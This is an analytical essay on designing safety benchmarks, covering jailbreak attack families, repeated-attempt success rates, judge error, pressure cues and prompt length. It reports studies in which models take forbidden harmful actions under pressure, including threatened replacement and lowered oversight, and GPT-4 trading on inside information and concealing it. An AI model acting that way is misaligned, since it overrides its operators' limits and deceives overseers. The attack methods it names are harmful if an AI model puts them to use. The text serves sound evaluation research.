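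In BLINDSPOT, Asif and colleagues run each attack family only in scenarios where it makes sense, with no fixed quotas, and calculate overall rates from those valid pairs. An illustrative grid in the paper has five families and five scenarios, with 15 valid pairs. Compliance drift, which moves gradually from legitimate requests to a forbidden one, fits all five scenarios, while reusing an expired approval fits only two. If every pair had the same number of runs, compliance drift would account for 33% of the runs and expired approvals for 13%. Leaving out nonsensical pairs is sensible, but it gives attacks that fit more scenarios more weight in the overall rate.

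The MLCommons benchmark has at least one attack from each of its eight categories. Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it reliably. It was the only attack in its category, so the results cover 11 attacks in seven categories. Each attack contributes roughly one eleventh of the results, and 11 attacks can't divide equally among seven categories, so some categories must count for more than others in the overall rate.

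| Benchmark | Attack groups | Tests in each group | Weight in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeClawBench | 6 overlapping families | 100 | Equal |
| BLINDSPOT | 22 families with overlapping labels | Varies | Higher for families that fit more scenarios |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 8 categories, 7 with results | Varies | Higher for categories with more attacks |

### The MLCommons benchmark's selection and results

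The MLCommons benchmark sends each seed request to a model both in plain form and inside an attack. The difference between the two results is the resilience gap:

Resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

The paired design separates the effect of the attacks from the model's existing weaknesses. A model that fails on 20% of the attack prompts has a gap of 18 points if it fails on 2% of the plain requests, but only 2 points if it fails on 18% of them.

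To choose the seed requests, Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts and tested them on 12 models. They kept prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, ranked these by the number of safe answers, and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 per hazard, which gave 264 seed requests. The procedure favours requests that most models handle safely without an attack, which leaves room for attacks to increase the number of unsafe answers. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting rates don't describe a random sample of harmful requests.

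The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. For each one, the team tried a range of documented settings on about 15 other seed requests and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. The benchmark tests strong versions of known attacks, so its success rates are probably higher than typical versions would achieve. One of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, had also helped generate the prompts for one attack and was among the eight models the benchmark later ranked. Maple and colleagues say this may have exaggerated Qwen2.5-7B's resilience gap.

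Across the eight open-weight models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. It was between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding, direct override and two categories of small text changes. The average gap therefore combines two categories that were about 25 and 22 points above the overall 11.08% baseline with four others that were only 1 to 4 points above it.

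The average depends on which attacks are included. If MLCommons added a twelfth attack that succeeded at the role-play category's rate of 35.7%, the overall rate would rise from 18.65% to about 20.1% even if the models stayed the same.

A low rate of unsafe responses for an attack family isn't always evidence of safety. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or that the judge may have failed to understand the responses. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. With encoding attacks, a weak model may give a harmless answer because it can't read the code, and a more capable successor could then do worse.

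Attacks also changed how the unsafe rate varied across hazards. On plain requests, it ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, all 11 hazards fell between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate rose by 15.11 points for violent crimes and fell by 2.64 points for sexual content. If a benchmark used different seed requests for each attack family, readers could easily mistake differences between hazards like these for differences between the attacks.

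The judge adds further uncertainty. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. A judge with those error rates should flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all of them are safe. The benchmark's overall rate under attack was only 18.65%, so the false alarm rate on its responses must have been lower than 37.9%. The size of the error in the published rates is therefore unclear and may differ between attack families.

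Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into less widely used languages was the most successful attack (96.0%) when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but the least successful (2.7%) when the judge was a language model. In one set of 50 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase-matching judge could count these as successes because they contained no refusal.

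MLCommons publishes overall results for each model and category results for all models combined, but not category results for each model. Maple and colleagues say they will release these once they can attach margins of error, which is a reasonable precaution. Until then, readers can't check whether a different balance of attacks would change the ranking.

### Equal prompt counts and unequal effort

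Two attack families can have 120 prompts each and still represent very different amounts of effort. The benchmark's builder may have tried dozens of settings for one attack and only one for the other. An attack may also get several attempts at each request and count as successful if any one of them works.

In the study by Fu and colleagues, human-written templates succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts on a ThinkSafe-trained version of Qwen3-8B, but with 339 attempts per behaviour, they succeeded at least once on 90.6% of behaviours. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so three attempts at a 1.4% rate would succeed on only about 4% of behaviours. Fu and colleagues therefore compare these at-least-once rates only within the same attack. Attempt counts also understate some of the effort. The automated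 search counts as three attempts, but it can run 20 parallel searches of three steps each before making them.

Repeated attempts can be effective without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 and collected 100 responses to each. Their model judge counted 50% of the requests as successful, compared with none when they collected one response to each. No attack in their main comparison exceeded 30% with the same model and judge. The 50% is uncertain because some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant. Even so, an attack that uses many attempts needs a baseline of plain requests with the same number of attempts.

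Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. One attack repeatedly rewrites the request and could initially generate up to 25 responses across five separate searches. The other, DeepInception, places the request in a science-fiction story and was initially allowed one response. Under these settings, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five responses and limited the rewriting attack to a single search with up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

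The experiment changed the number of responses and the arrangement of the search together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the reversal. The researchers also don't claim statistical significance. Still, the gaps correspond to 16 and 25 of the 50 requests, and differences that large seem unlikely to be due to chance.

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a model that always responds safely will appear to fail on 2% of requests after one attempt and 40% after 25.

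Trying several versions of an attack has a similar effect. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested the three templates supplied with PAIR, an attack in which one language model revises prompts for use against another. On 100 HarmBench requests, they compared the best single template with the union of all three, which counts a request if any template succeeds:

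| Target model | Best template | Union of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% |

The paper argues that the templates succeed on different requests, so results for the best one understate a model's exposure. That probably explains part of the gain from combining them, but combining them also triples the number of attempts. Running the best template three times might have produced some of the same gain.

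The difference was larger for an encoding attack with 36 settings. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, the average setting on 16%, and at least one setting on every request. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose reporting the union together with a measure of how unusual the best result is:

Variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) / best rate

A value of 0 means all the settings work equally well. Here it was 0.80, because the best rate was about five times the average. If a benchmark tested this encoding attack at its best setting and one from another family at an average setting, the encoding family would look more dangerous largely because the builder had put more work into it.

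In the invented benchmark, each attack family should get one response per prompt and a similar budget for tuning its prompts on separate seed requests. The builder should record how many settings were tried. If the benchmark also measures persistent attackers, every family and the plain requests should get the same number of attempts, and the report should give the average success rate per attempt and how often at least one attempt succeeds. Families with equal numbers of responses may still use different amounts of computation, because some attacks use additional models to search for prompts.

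Unequal effort affects a ranking of models less than a ranking of attacks, as long as every model faces the same prompts and the same number of attempts. In the test with 36 encoding settings, the three target models ranked in the same order by best, average and union rates. Asif and colleagues found that the share of configurations with at least one failure rose from 3% after one run to 11% after ten for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 59% to 87% for Mistral Large 3. All 13 models ranked in the same order after one run and after ten.

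When two models are close, their order can still depend on whether success is counted per attempt or per behaviour. In Fu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, human-written templates succeeded in 26.1% of attempts against the ThinkSafe version and 31.5% against the OPSA version. But they succeeded at least once on all 159 behaviours with ThinkSafe and on 96.9% with OPSA, a difference of five behaviours.

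## Covering pressure cues

The invented benchmark treats pressure and attack family as separate factors because they can lead a model to comply for different reasons. Attack families such as role-play and encoding change how a request looks, so a model that complies may have failed to recognise the harm. A pressure cue, such as a manager waiting for the answer, adds a reason to comply without disguising the request, so a model that complies because of it had the information it needed to refuse.

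The table gives one harmless example of each of five common kinds of cue. In each example, a library visitor wants to borrow a book without a card.

| Cue | Reason it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | There is no time | "The reading group starts in five minutes." |
| Authority | Someone important wants it | "The head librarian sent me to fetch it." |
| Claimed approval | Someone has already allowed it | "Your colleague said it was fine." |
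| Gradual escalation | It is only slightly more than last time | First the visitor reads the book at the desk, then in the café, then at home |
| Threatened loss | Refusal will cost someone something | "I'll fail my course without it." |

Pressure cues can be hard to distinguish from attacks. Many persuasion attacks appeal to authority or urgency, and BLINDSPOT counts a gradual move towards a forbidden request as an attack family. A simple check is to delete the text in question. If the same plain request remains, the deleted text was pressure. A benchmark that has both a persuasion family and a pressure factor should keep these five cues out of the persuasion prompts, because otherwise some of its "no pressure" prompts will contain pressure.

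### Writing the pressure versions

Every scenario (a seed request with its attack wording already in place) needs a version with no cue. The 720 prompts could consist of 180 scenarios, each written in four versions: one with no cue, one with urgency, one with authority and one with threatened loss.

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 36 of the 180 scenarios without a cue (20%) and to 48 when urgency is added (27%). Both conditions use the same scenarios, so Miller's paired method applies. If urgency turns 15 safe responses unsafe and 3 unsafe ones safe, the 6.7-point change has a margin of error of 4.5 points. However, reusing scenarios makes the overall rate less precise. If the correlation between versions of a scenario is 0.5, the 720 prompts give about as much information as 288 independent ones.

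The builder should add one cue at a time. "The director needs this within the hour" contains both authority and urgency, so a test that uses it can't show which of them mattered. Combinations can have their own condition later. Because the cue also adds words, the no-pressure version needs a neutral sentence of similar length.

Each cue needs several wordings, assigned to scenarios at random within each attack family. If an urgency cue has only one wording, evaluators cannot separate the effect of urgency from the effect of that sentence.

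A benchmark should vary the intensity of a pressure cue separately from its type. For urgency, the deadline could be a month, a day or an hour away, with the same sender and the same consequences for missing it. Intensity has no common scale across types, so nobody can say whether a one-hour deadline is stronger or weaker than a request from a director. If each type appears at only one intensity, a ranking of types only ranks the particular sentences the builder wrote.

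The main result is the change from the no-pressure version, in percentage points. The report should also give the baseline rate and the number of responses that changed in each direction.

### When one wording produces the effect

A change of 6.7 points with a margin of 4.5 looks like good evidence that urgency makes the model less safe. But suppose the builder used four wordings, each in 45 scenarios, and the results split like this:

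| Urgency wording | Unsafe without the cue | Unsafe with the cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline later today | 9 of 45 | 10 of 45 | +2 points |
| A request for a quick answer | 9 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 |
| A flight about to board | 9 of 45 | 10 of 45 | +2 points |
| No time for the usual checks | 9 of 45 | 19 of 45 | +22 points |
| All four | 36 of 180 | 48 of 180 | +7 points |

The last wording accounts for 10 of the 12 additional unsafe responses. Without it, the change is 1.5 points. Unlike the others, it suggests skipping the checks as well as hurrying, and the model may be responding to that suggestion.

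The 4.5-point margin applies only to these four sentences. To generalise to other ways of expressing urgency, the builder has to treat each wording as one observation. The average change across the four wordings is then 6.7 points, with a margin of about 17 points, so the data are compatible with no general effect.

The 45 scenarios that received the last wording might also have been unusually sensitive to pressure. The builder can test this by swapping wordings between scenarios. If the last wording still produces a large change in its new scenarios, the wording is responsible.

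### Lumen-bench: one added sentence

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested one-sentence cues on 30 models that can act through software tools. They wrote 108 workplace requests in Portuguese for clearly wrong actions, such as deleting documents before a court can demand them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. The requests contain no jailbreak wording.

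Each request has six variants. One has no pressure cue, and each of the other five adds a sentence about a superior who wants it done (authority), a deadline (urgency), what colleagues usually do (social), clearance already given (justification) or earlier cooperation (incremental). Every cue has four wordings in each language. The researchers also used two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The "ethical" prompt tells the model to refuse unethical requests, and the "neutral" prompt omits that instruction. There are 6,480 cases per model and 194,400 in all.

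The main measure is the share of cases in which the model's tool calls carry out the harm, according to a model judge. A case counts even if the model objects in words while acting. The rates across all 30 models were:

| Cue | Ethical prompt | Change | Neutral prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35% | | 12.27% | |
| Social | 1.74% | −0.61 | 10.68% | −1.59 |
| Urgency | 2.49% | +0.14 | 14.03% | +1.76 |
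| Authority | 3.04% | +0.69 | 14.76% | +2.49 |
| Incremental | 3.14% | +0.79 | 15.02% | +2.75 |
| Justification | 3.79% | +1.44 | 15.10% | +2.83 |

Four of the five cues raised the rate under both system prompts, though by less than 3 percentage points. Changing the system prompt had a much larger effect, raising the overall rate from 2.76% to 13.64%. A benchmark that lets the system prompt vary along with the pressure could easily lead researchers to attribute the prompt's effect to the cues.

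The social cue lowered the rate compared with the no-pressure version. Without that version for comparison, the social cue would have looked like the weakest form of pressure. Bonás and colleagues suggest that models may recognise a familiar manipulation tactic, but their experiment can't test this.

The order of the top three cues is uncertain. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, the odds of a harmful action were about 1.4 times as high with an authority cue as with no cue (95% interval 1.1 to 1.8). The odds with a justification cue were 1.12 times those with an authority cue (interval 0.96 to 1.30). These intervals allow for repeated results from the same model but not for the small number of wordings.

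Some of the wordings also mix cues. In one authority sentence, a vice-president asks for the task "urgently". An urgency sentence adds that there is no time for the normal process, much like the influential wording in the invented example. An incremental sentence describes the request as a small extension of something "already approved", which is close to claimed approval. That overlap might help explain why incremental and justification scored almost the same under the neutral prompt.

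Bonás and colleagues don't break the results down by wording, so readers can't tell whether one wording produced most of any effect. The design would make this hard to establish anyway. Each combination of language and system prompt has 648 cases, or 108 requests times six variants, so each request seems to have received only one of the four wordings for each cue. Differences between wordings would then be mixed up with differences between requests, with 27 requests per wording if the split was even.

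The table averages over 30 models, but five of them (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B) account for about 70% of all the harmful actions, so the changes in the table largely reflect those five. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in any of their 6,480 cases, so the benchmark can't be used to tell which of the three would hold out longest under stronger pressure.

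A score of zero can also mean that a model rarely acts. Bonás and colleagues checked for this by running 11 legitimate tasks in every language under both system prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. The legitimate tasks had no pressure versions. Adding the same cues to these tasks would show whether a deadline makes a model more willing to do wrong or just more willing to use its tools.

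The researchers also tested whether each cue's effect differed between English and the other languages. None of the 40 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. This is weak evidence that pressure works equally well in every language, because the differences were small and no bilingual reviewer systematically checked the translated cues.

### PropensityBench: twelve rising levels

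*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) applies pressure through a series of increasingly forceful messages. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself). Each scenario gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause.

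Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, which the instructions attribute to the system behind the tool. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

At level 0, the model is given only the task. Each of the next 12 levels adds one pressure message. The model gets up to 12 turns per level, and the whole history stays in the conversation, which can reach 156 turns. The run ends when the model calls the forbidden tool or when all the levels are finished.

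Each run uses one of six pressure dimensions:

| Dimension | How the pressure rises | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | The organisation's losses grow | 49.0% |
| Evaluation awareness | Oversight and the risk of detection fall | 48.2% |
| Resource deprivation | Computing power and reliable data run short | 48.2% |
| Time | The deadline moves from over six months to under an hour | 46.4% |
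| Self-preservation | The model faces restriction or replacement | 45.3% |
| Power-seeking | Success would bring more influence and access | 42.8% |

Crossing 979 scenarios with six dimensions gives 5,874 tasks. A model failed a task if it called the forbidden tool at any level. Evaluation awareness and power-seeking are closer to opportunity and reward than to pressure in the everyday sense, but they raised the failure rate about as much as the other dimensions. The average failure rates are similar across dimensions because the models have different weaknesses. GPT-4o, for example, failed 55.2% of evaluation-awareness tasks and 35.7% of self-preservation tasks.

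Across the 12 models, the average failure rate was 18.6% at level 0 and 46.9% by the end of level 12. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and left its function and the warnings unchanged, the final figure was 64.2%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates say little about newer ones. The pattern of results for five of them is still useful for anyone designing a pressure test:

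| Model | Level 0 | By the end of level 12 | Change | Share of initially safe tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | +8.3 | 8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | +17.6 | 21% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | +17.4 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | +41.4 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | +74.1 | 77% |

The last column divides the change by the share of tasks that the model handled safely at level 0. By the change alone, o3-mini and Qwen 3 8B are equally sensitive to pressure. But Qwen 3 8B had already failed more than half the tasks without pressure, and under pressure it failed about twice as large a share of the rest as o3-mini did.

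The design allows several explanations for the rise between level 0 and level 12. Sehwag and colleagues define seven ranks of sender, from automated notices to executives and board members, and the rank rises or stays the same as the messages intensify. A failure at level 10 could therefore be a response to the deadline or to the person who set it. The builder could separate the two effects by sending a one-hour deadline in an automated notice and a six-month deadline from an executive.

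Each message also combines five components of its dimension. A time message, for example, can mention the deadline, the consequences of delay and how closely managers are watching. The dimensions themselves may overlap. In a shortened sample run in the paper, one message gives the model 96 hours to finish and says unauthorised actions have about a 9% chance of being detected.

A longer run also gives the model more chances to fail. Level 0 allows up to 12 turns and the full run up to 156, and the safe tool returns errors throughout. If the model gives up, the next message arrives anyway. GPT-4o correctly gave up at 52.1% of levels, but it had to make the same decision again at the next level.

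As with repeated attempts at an attack, the cumulative failure rate can therefore rise steeply even if the pressure has no effect. A constant 5% chance of failing at each level adds up to 49% by the end of level 12. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results show why the rate at each level matters. Of the tasks it had not yet failed, it failed 4% at level 0, then roughly 28% at level 1, 29% at level 2, 26% at level 3, 19% at level 4 and 11% at level 5. The jump after level 0 suggests that the first message mattered a good deal. The later rates show no sign that stronger messages had more effect, although the remaining tasks were probably the ones the model found easiest to handle safely.

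Sehwag and colleagues have evidence that the messages influenced the models. When tools had openly harmful names, more than 90% of the forbidden calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a pressure message. Many models also mentioned the pressure when they explained their choice. However, a neutral reminder might also prompt a model to try something new when its only permitted tool keeps failing.

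A better baseline would have the same number of turns, errors and messages, but no pressure in the messages. The scenario format already has a field for neutral messages, so this control would be fairly easy to add. A second control would start some runs at level 6 or 12, so that intensity no longer rises with the length of the conversation.

### Testing the measure of pressure

A pressure score can be wrong even when the prompts are sound. The builder can test it easily with artificial responses, because the correct score is known in advance. Three useful sets are responses that refuse every request, responses that comply with every request, and real responses shuffled at random across the prompts.

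Counting the scenarios that were safe without a cue and unsafe with it is a poor measure of sensitivity to pressure, because random responses can score higher than real ones. The earlier model gave 36 unsafe responses without a cue and 48 with an urgency cue, and its score on this measure is 15. After shuffling, both conditions have an unsafe rate of about 23%, and chance alone produces about 32 such scenarios, roughly twice the real score. The net change in unsafe responses avoids this problem because its expected value after shuffling is zero.

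The resistant and agreeing responses also have a net change of zero, although one set is entirely safe and the other entirely unsafe, so the baseline rate has to appear beside the change. A fourth set of responses that comply only when a cue is present should produce a change of 100 points, which confirms that the score can detect an effect.

Different baselines make models hard to compare, as with o3-mini and Qwen 3 8B. One remedy is to compare models only on items that all of them handled correctly without pressure, so that every model starts from the same point. A ranking that holds on both these items and the full set is more convincing than one that appears only on the full set.

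However, the smaller set contains only items that were easy for the weakest model, and adding another weak model makes it smaller still. Some items will also qualify by luck. A model that refuses a request nine times out of ten will usually pass the first test, and then has a 10% chance of failing the next one even without pressure. The builder should rerun the no-pressure versions of the selected items and measure the change from that second run.

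### Short cues and longer tasks

One objection to one-sentence cues is that real pressure builds up. A deadline matters more after three failed attempts, and a claim of earlier cooperation is odd at the start of a conversation. Lumen-bench's incremental cue refers to a history that the model never saw. Gradual escalation is therefore the one type listed that a single message can't properly test.

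In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) argue that the pressure that matters for models on long tasks comes from the task itself, as permitted options run out. In a preliminary test on a travel-planning benchmark, they extended some tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50 and added occasional tool errors to others, without any urgent or threatening text. Both changes reduced the share of constraints the models satisfied.

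That result only partly supports the objection, because a model may simply lose track of constraints such as budget and cuisine over 50 steps. Jiang and Tang attribute the failures of smaller models mainly to forgetting.

Their main experiment used travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical scenario. They added strict rules and gave the models goals that conflicted with them. For each model, they measured the average share of applicable rules followed at each step, and how often the model reached its goal:

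| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Change | Change in goal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | −10.4 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | −13.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | −3.4 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | −22.4 | −7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | −16.6 | +8.1 |

Jiang and Tang interpret this as models trading safety for success. That fits GPT-4o, which broke more rules and reached its goal more often, better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose safety and success scores both fell. The goal measure also counts a justified refusal as a success when a task is impossible within the rules, so a higher score doesn't always mean that breaking rules helped.

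These drops are larger than the changes of up to 3 points in Lumen-bench, but the two aren't comparable, because the drops are in the share of rules followed during a task, while Lumen-bench measures the share of requests that end in a harmful action. The long tasks also varied more than just the pressure. When a goal conflicts with a rule, following the rule means failing the task, which could lower the scores even without urgent language.

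One travel task helps separate the effect of urgent wording from that of the situation. The model had to reach Tokyo by 9:00 without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. With urgent wording, the model searched the trains, found no solution and decided to book a flight as an exception. Without it, the model also found no solution, but refused. This is a single case, but it suggests that a short cue can still matter late in a long task.

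Jiang and Tang also tried shielding the system's planner from both the urgent messages and the tool failures. The drop in rule-following shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. Most of GPT-4o's drop remained, which suggests that the conflict between goal and rule caused much of it.

One-sentence cues are still the better choice for most of a benchmark. They take little compute to run on many scenarios, and comparison with a no-pressure version isolates their effect. But they can't show how often a model would break the rules under pressure during a day's work, so the builder can add a smaller set of long tasks. Each task can be run with and without a conflict between the goal and the rules, using urgent messages and then neutral ones in each case. All four versions should have the same number of steps and tool errors.

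## Controlling prompt length

Attacks and pressure cues usually lengthen a prompt, so the invented benchmark treats length as a separate factor. Prompt lengths also differ greatly between published benchmarks, which makes their results hard to compare.

### How much lengths differ

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, measured prompt length in five open safety datasets. The median was between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate, or about a sentence or two. In GretelAI and WildGuardMix it was over 700 characters, the length of a paragraph. They treat this difference as a possible confound, since short prompts may test a specific weakness while long ones describe a whole situation.

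Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, give lengths in tokens for HarmBench and for WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts with jailbreak wording:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Shortest | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain harmful requests | 400 | 6 | 17 | 18 | 39 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 2,000 | 18 | 126 | 142 | 614 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 210 | 14 | 157 | 191 | 601 |

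The creators of WildJailbreak had language models rewrite plain requests with two to seven jailbreak tactics each, so the extra length arrived together with the attacks. Saglam and Kalogerias ran five models on both harmful sets. With no added defence, a moderation classifier flagged responses to these shares of the prompts:

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 0.9% |
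| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 10.5% | 13.9% |

Four of the models have rates 3 to 7 points higher on WildJailbreak than on HarmBench. Jailbreak wording could explain the increase, but the average WildJailbreak prompt is also eight times as long as the average HarmBench prompt, and the two sets contain different requests. The results can't show which difference mattered. GPT-OSS-20B's lower rate on WildJailbreak is just as hard to interpret, because the model may recognise the attacks or may be more cautious with long prompts of any kind.

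### Why length might matter

Length could affect a model's behaviour in several ways, and each calls for a different test.

| Possible cause | How it would work | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| More context | The added text gives the model reasons or material for an unsafe answer | Replace it with irrelevant text of the same length |
| Buried request | The harmful part makes up less of the prompt and gets less weight | Fix the total length and vary the harmful share |
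| Distance from safety training | The training examples were mostly short, so refusal works less well on long prompts | Train copies of a model on safety examples of different lengths |
| Truncation | Software cuts off part of the prompt or the answer | Raise the limit and run the prompts again |

A response can be cut off even when the prompt fits. Saglam and Kalogerias generated only 128 tokens per response, reasoning that one harmful passage within that limit is enough for the classifier to flag the response. A model that answers a role-play prompt with a long opening scene might not reach the harmful part in 128 tokens. If that happened often, the WildJailbreak rates would be too low.

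Prompt length can also affect the score indirectly, because a longer prompt may draw a longer answer, which the judge may score differently. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested this by pairing each AdvBench prompt with a terse refusal and with a refusal padded with empty sentences. The judge gave both the safest score. In a separate set of 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, longer ones tended to score as slightly more harmful (a correlation of 0.21), although 96% of the refusals still got the safest score.

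### Experiments that pad a fixed request

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to fixed tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless multi-step tasks for models that can use software tools. The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, articles on the task's topic or descriptions of other tasks, placed either before or after the task description.

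With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as the prompt approached the model's limit. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high at every length.

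No single rule explains these results for all models. If padding simply hid the harmful request, refusals should have fallen for every model. Truncation may have contributed to DeepSeek-V3.1's late rise, but a model can also perform poorly near its context limit without losing any text.

A model's refusal rate can change without its safety changing. When prompts were padded, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that can no longer finish any task does less harm, however often it refuses. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A test of prompt length should therefore include harmless tasks padded in the same way.

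The kind of padding and its position mattered as well. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction as padding, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Token count alone can't explain these differences. The two models' refusal rates began to change only after about 5,000 tokens or more, so the experiment is weak evidence about the difference between a 50-token prompt and a 300-token one.

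*LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of text length from the effect of burying an unsafe passage. It tests guardrails, which are models that screen text for harmful content. One version of the test surrounds the unsafe passage with harmless text, and another repeats the passage to fill the same length. As the text grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe examples that the guardrails caught fell from 76% to 25% with harmless text, and from about 85% to 68% with repetition. Burying the passage therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the 51-point drop with harmless text. Repetition also gives a guardrail more chances to detect the harm, so the smaller drop with repetition may understate the effect of length. Chat models might behave differently because they have to answer a request as well as classify it.

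Some evidence also suggests that added context matters because of its content. *LongSafety* (2025) paired 200 instructions with contexts of different lengths, and Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew. But the shortest contexts kept the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful topic, so content changed along with length. The paper suggests that relevance influenced some models' safety more than length did.

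None of these experiments tests distance from safety training directly. That would require models whose safety examples are known, and most developers don't publish theirs.

### The insider-trading prompt in 200 versions

Padding leaves the request unchanged but can produce odd prompts. Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, instead rewrote a prompt at different lengths. The prompt was an insider-trading scenario that other researchers released in November 2023, in which GPT-4 often traded on inside information and then concealed it. A fuller account, Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes 200 variants intended to have the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model received every variant 100 times. The violation rate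 is the percentage of runs in which the model carried out the illegal trade.

| Model | Much shorter | Published prompt and similar lengths | Much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA 2 | Lower | Published prompt in line with others of its length | Higher |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Lower | Highest | Lower |
| Qwen 3 | About 0% | About 31% on the published prompt, similar on nearby lengths | Very low |
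| LLaMA 3.3 | Near 0% | Over 85% on the published prompt, lower and more variable on nearby lengths | High and variable |

The Aithos Foundation account is inconsistent about LLaMA 3.3. One passage says the model refused almost perfectly on the much longer variants, while others describe high and variable violation rates. The table follows the second description.

Only LLaMA 2's results fit the idea that longer prompts are generally riskier. Qwen 3 and the four models in the third row did worst at intermediate lengths, near that of the published prompt. Length alone could explain these results only if it affected different models differently.

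The experiment also can't isolate the effect of length, because the variants differ in wording and structure too. A much shorter version may drop a detail that encouraged the trade, and a much longer one may add a reason to refuse. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, had already tested an insider-trading scenario with superficial changes such as paraphrased sentences and different formatting. Three models' violation rates rose from 0% to between 70% and 88%. Because such changes can have effects that large, it would be unwise to attribute the differences between the length classes to length.

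All the variants also describe a single scenario, so the results provide little evidence about other requests.

Libert and Henselmans also suggest that the published prompt entered the training data of Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 and created a narrow blind spot around its wording. Both models are recent enough for this to be possible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare copies of a model trained with and without the prompt. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published prompt, although, according to Libert and Henselmans, it shouldn't have seen that prompt.

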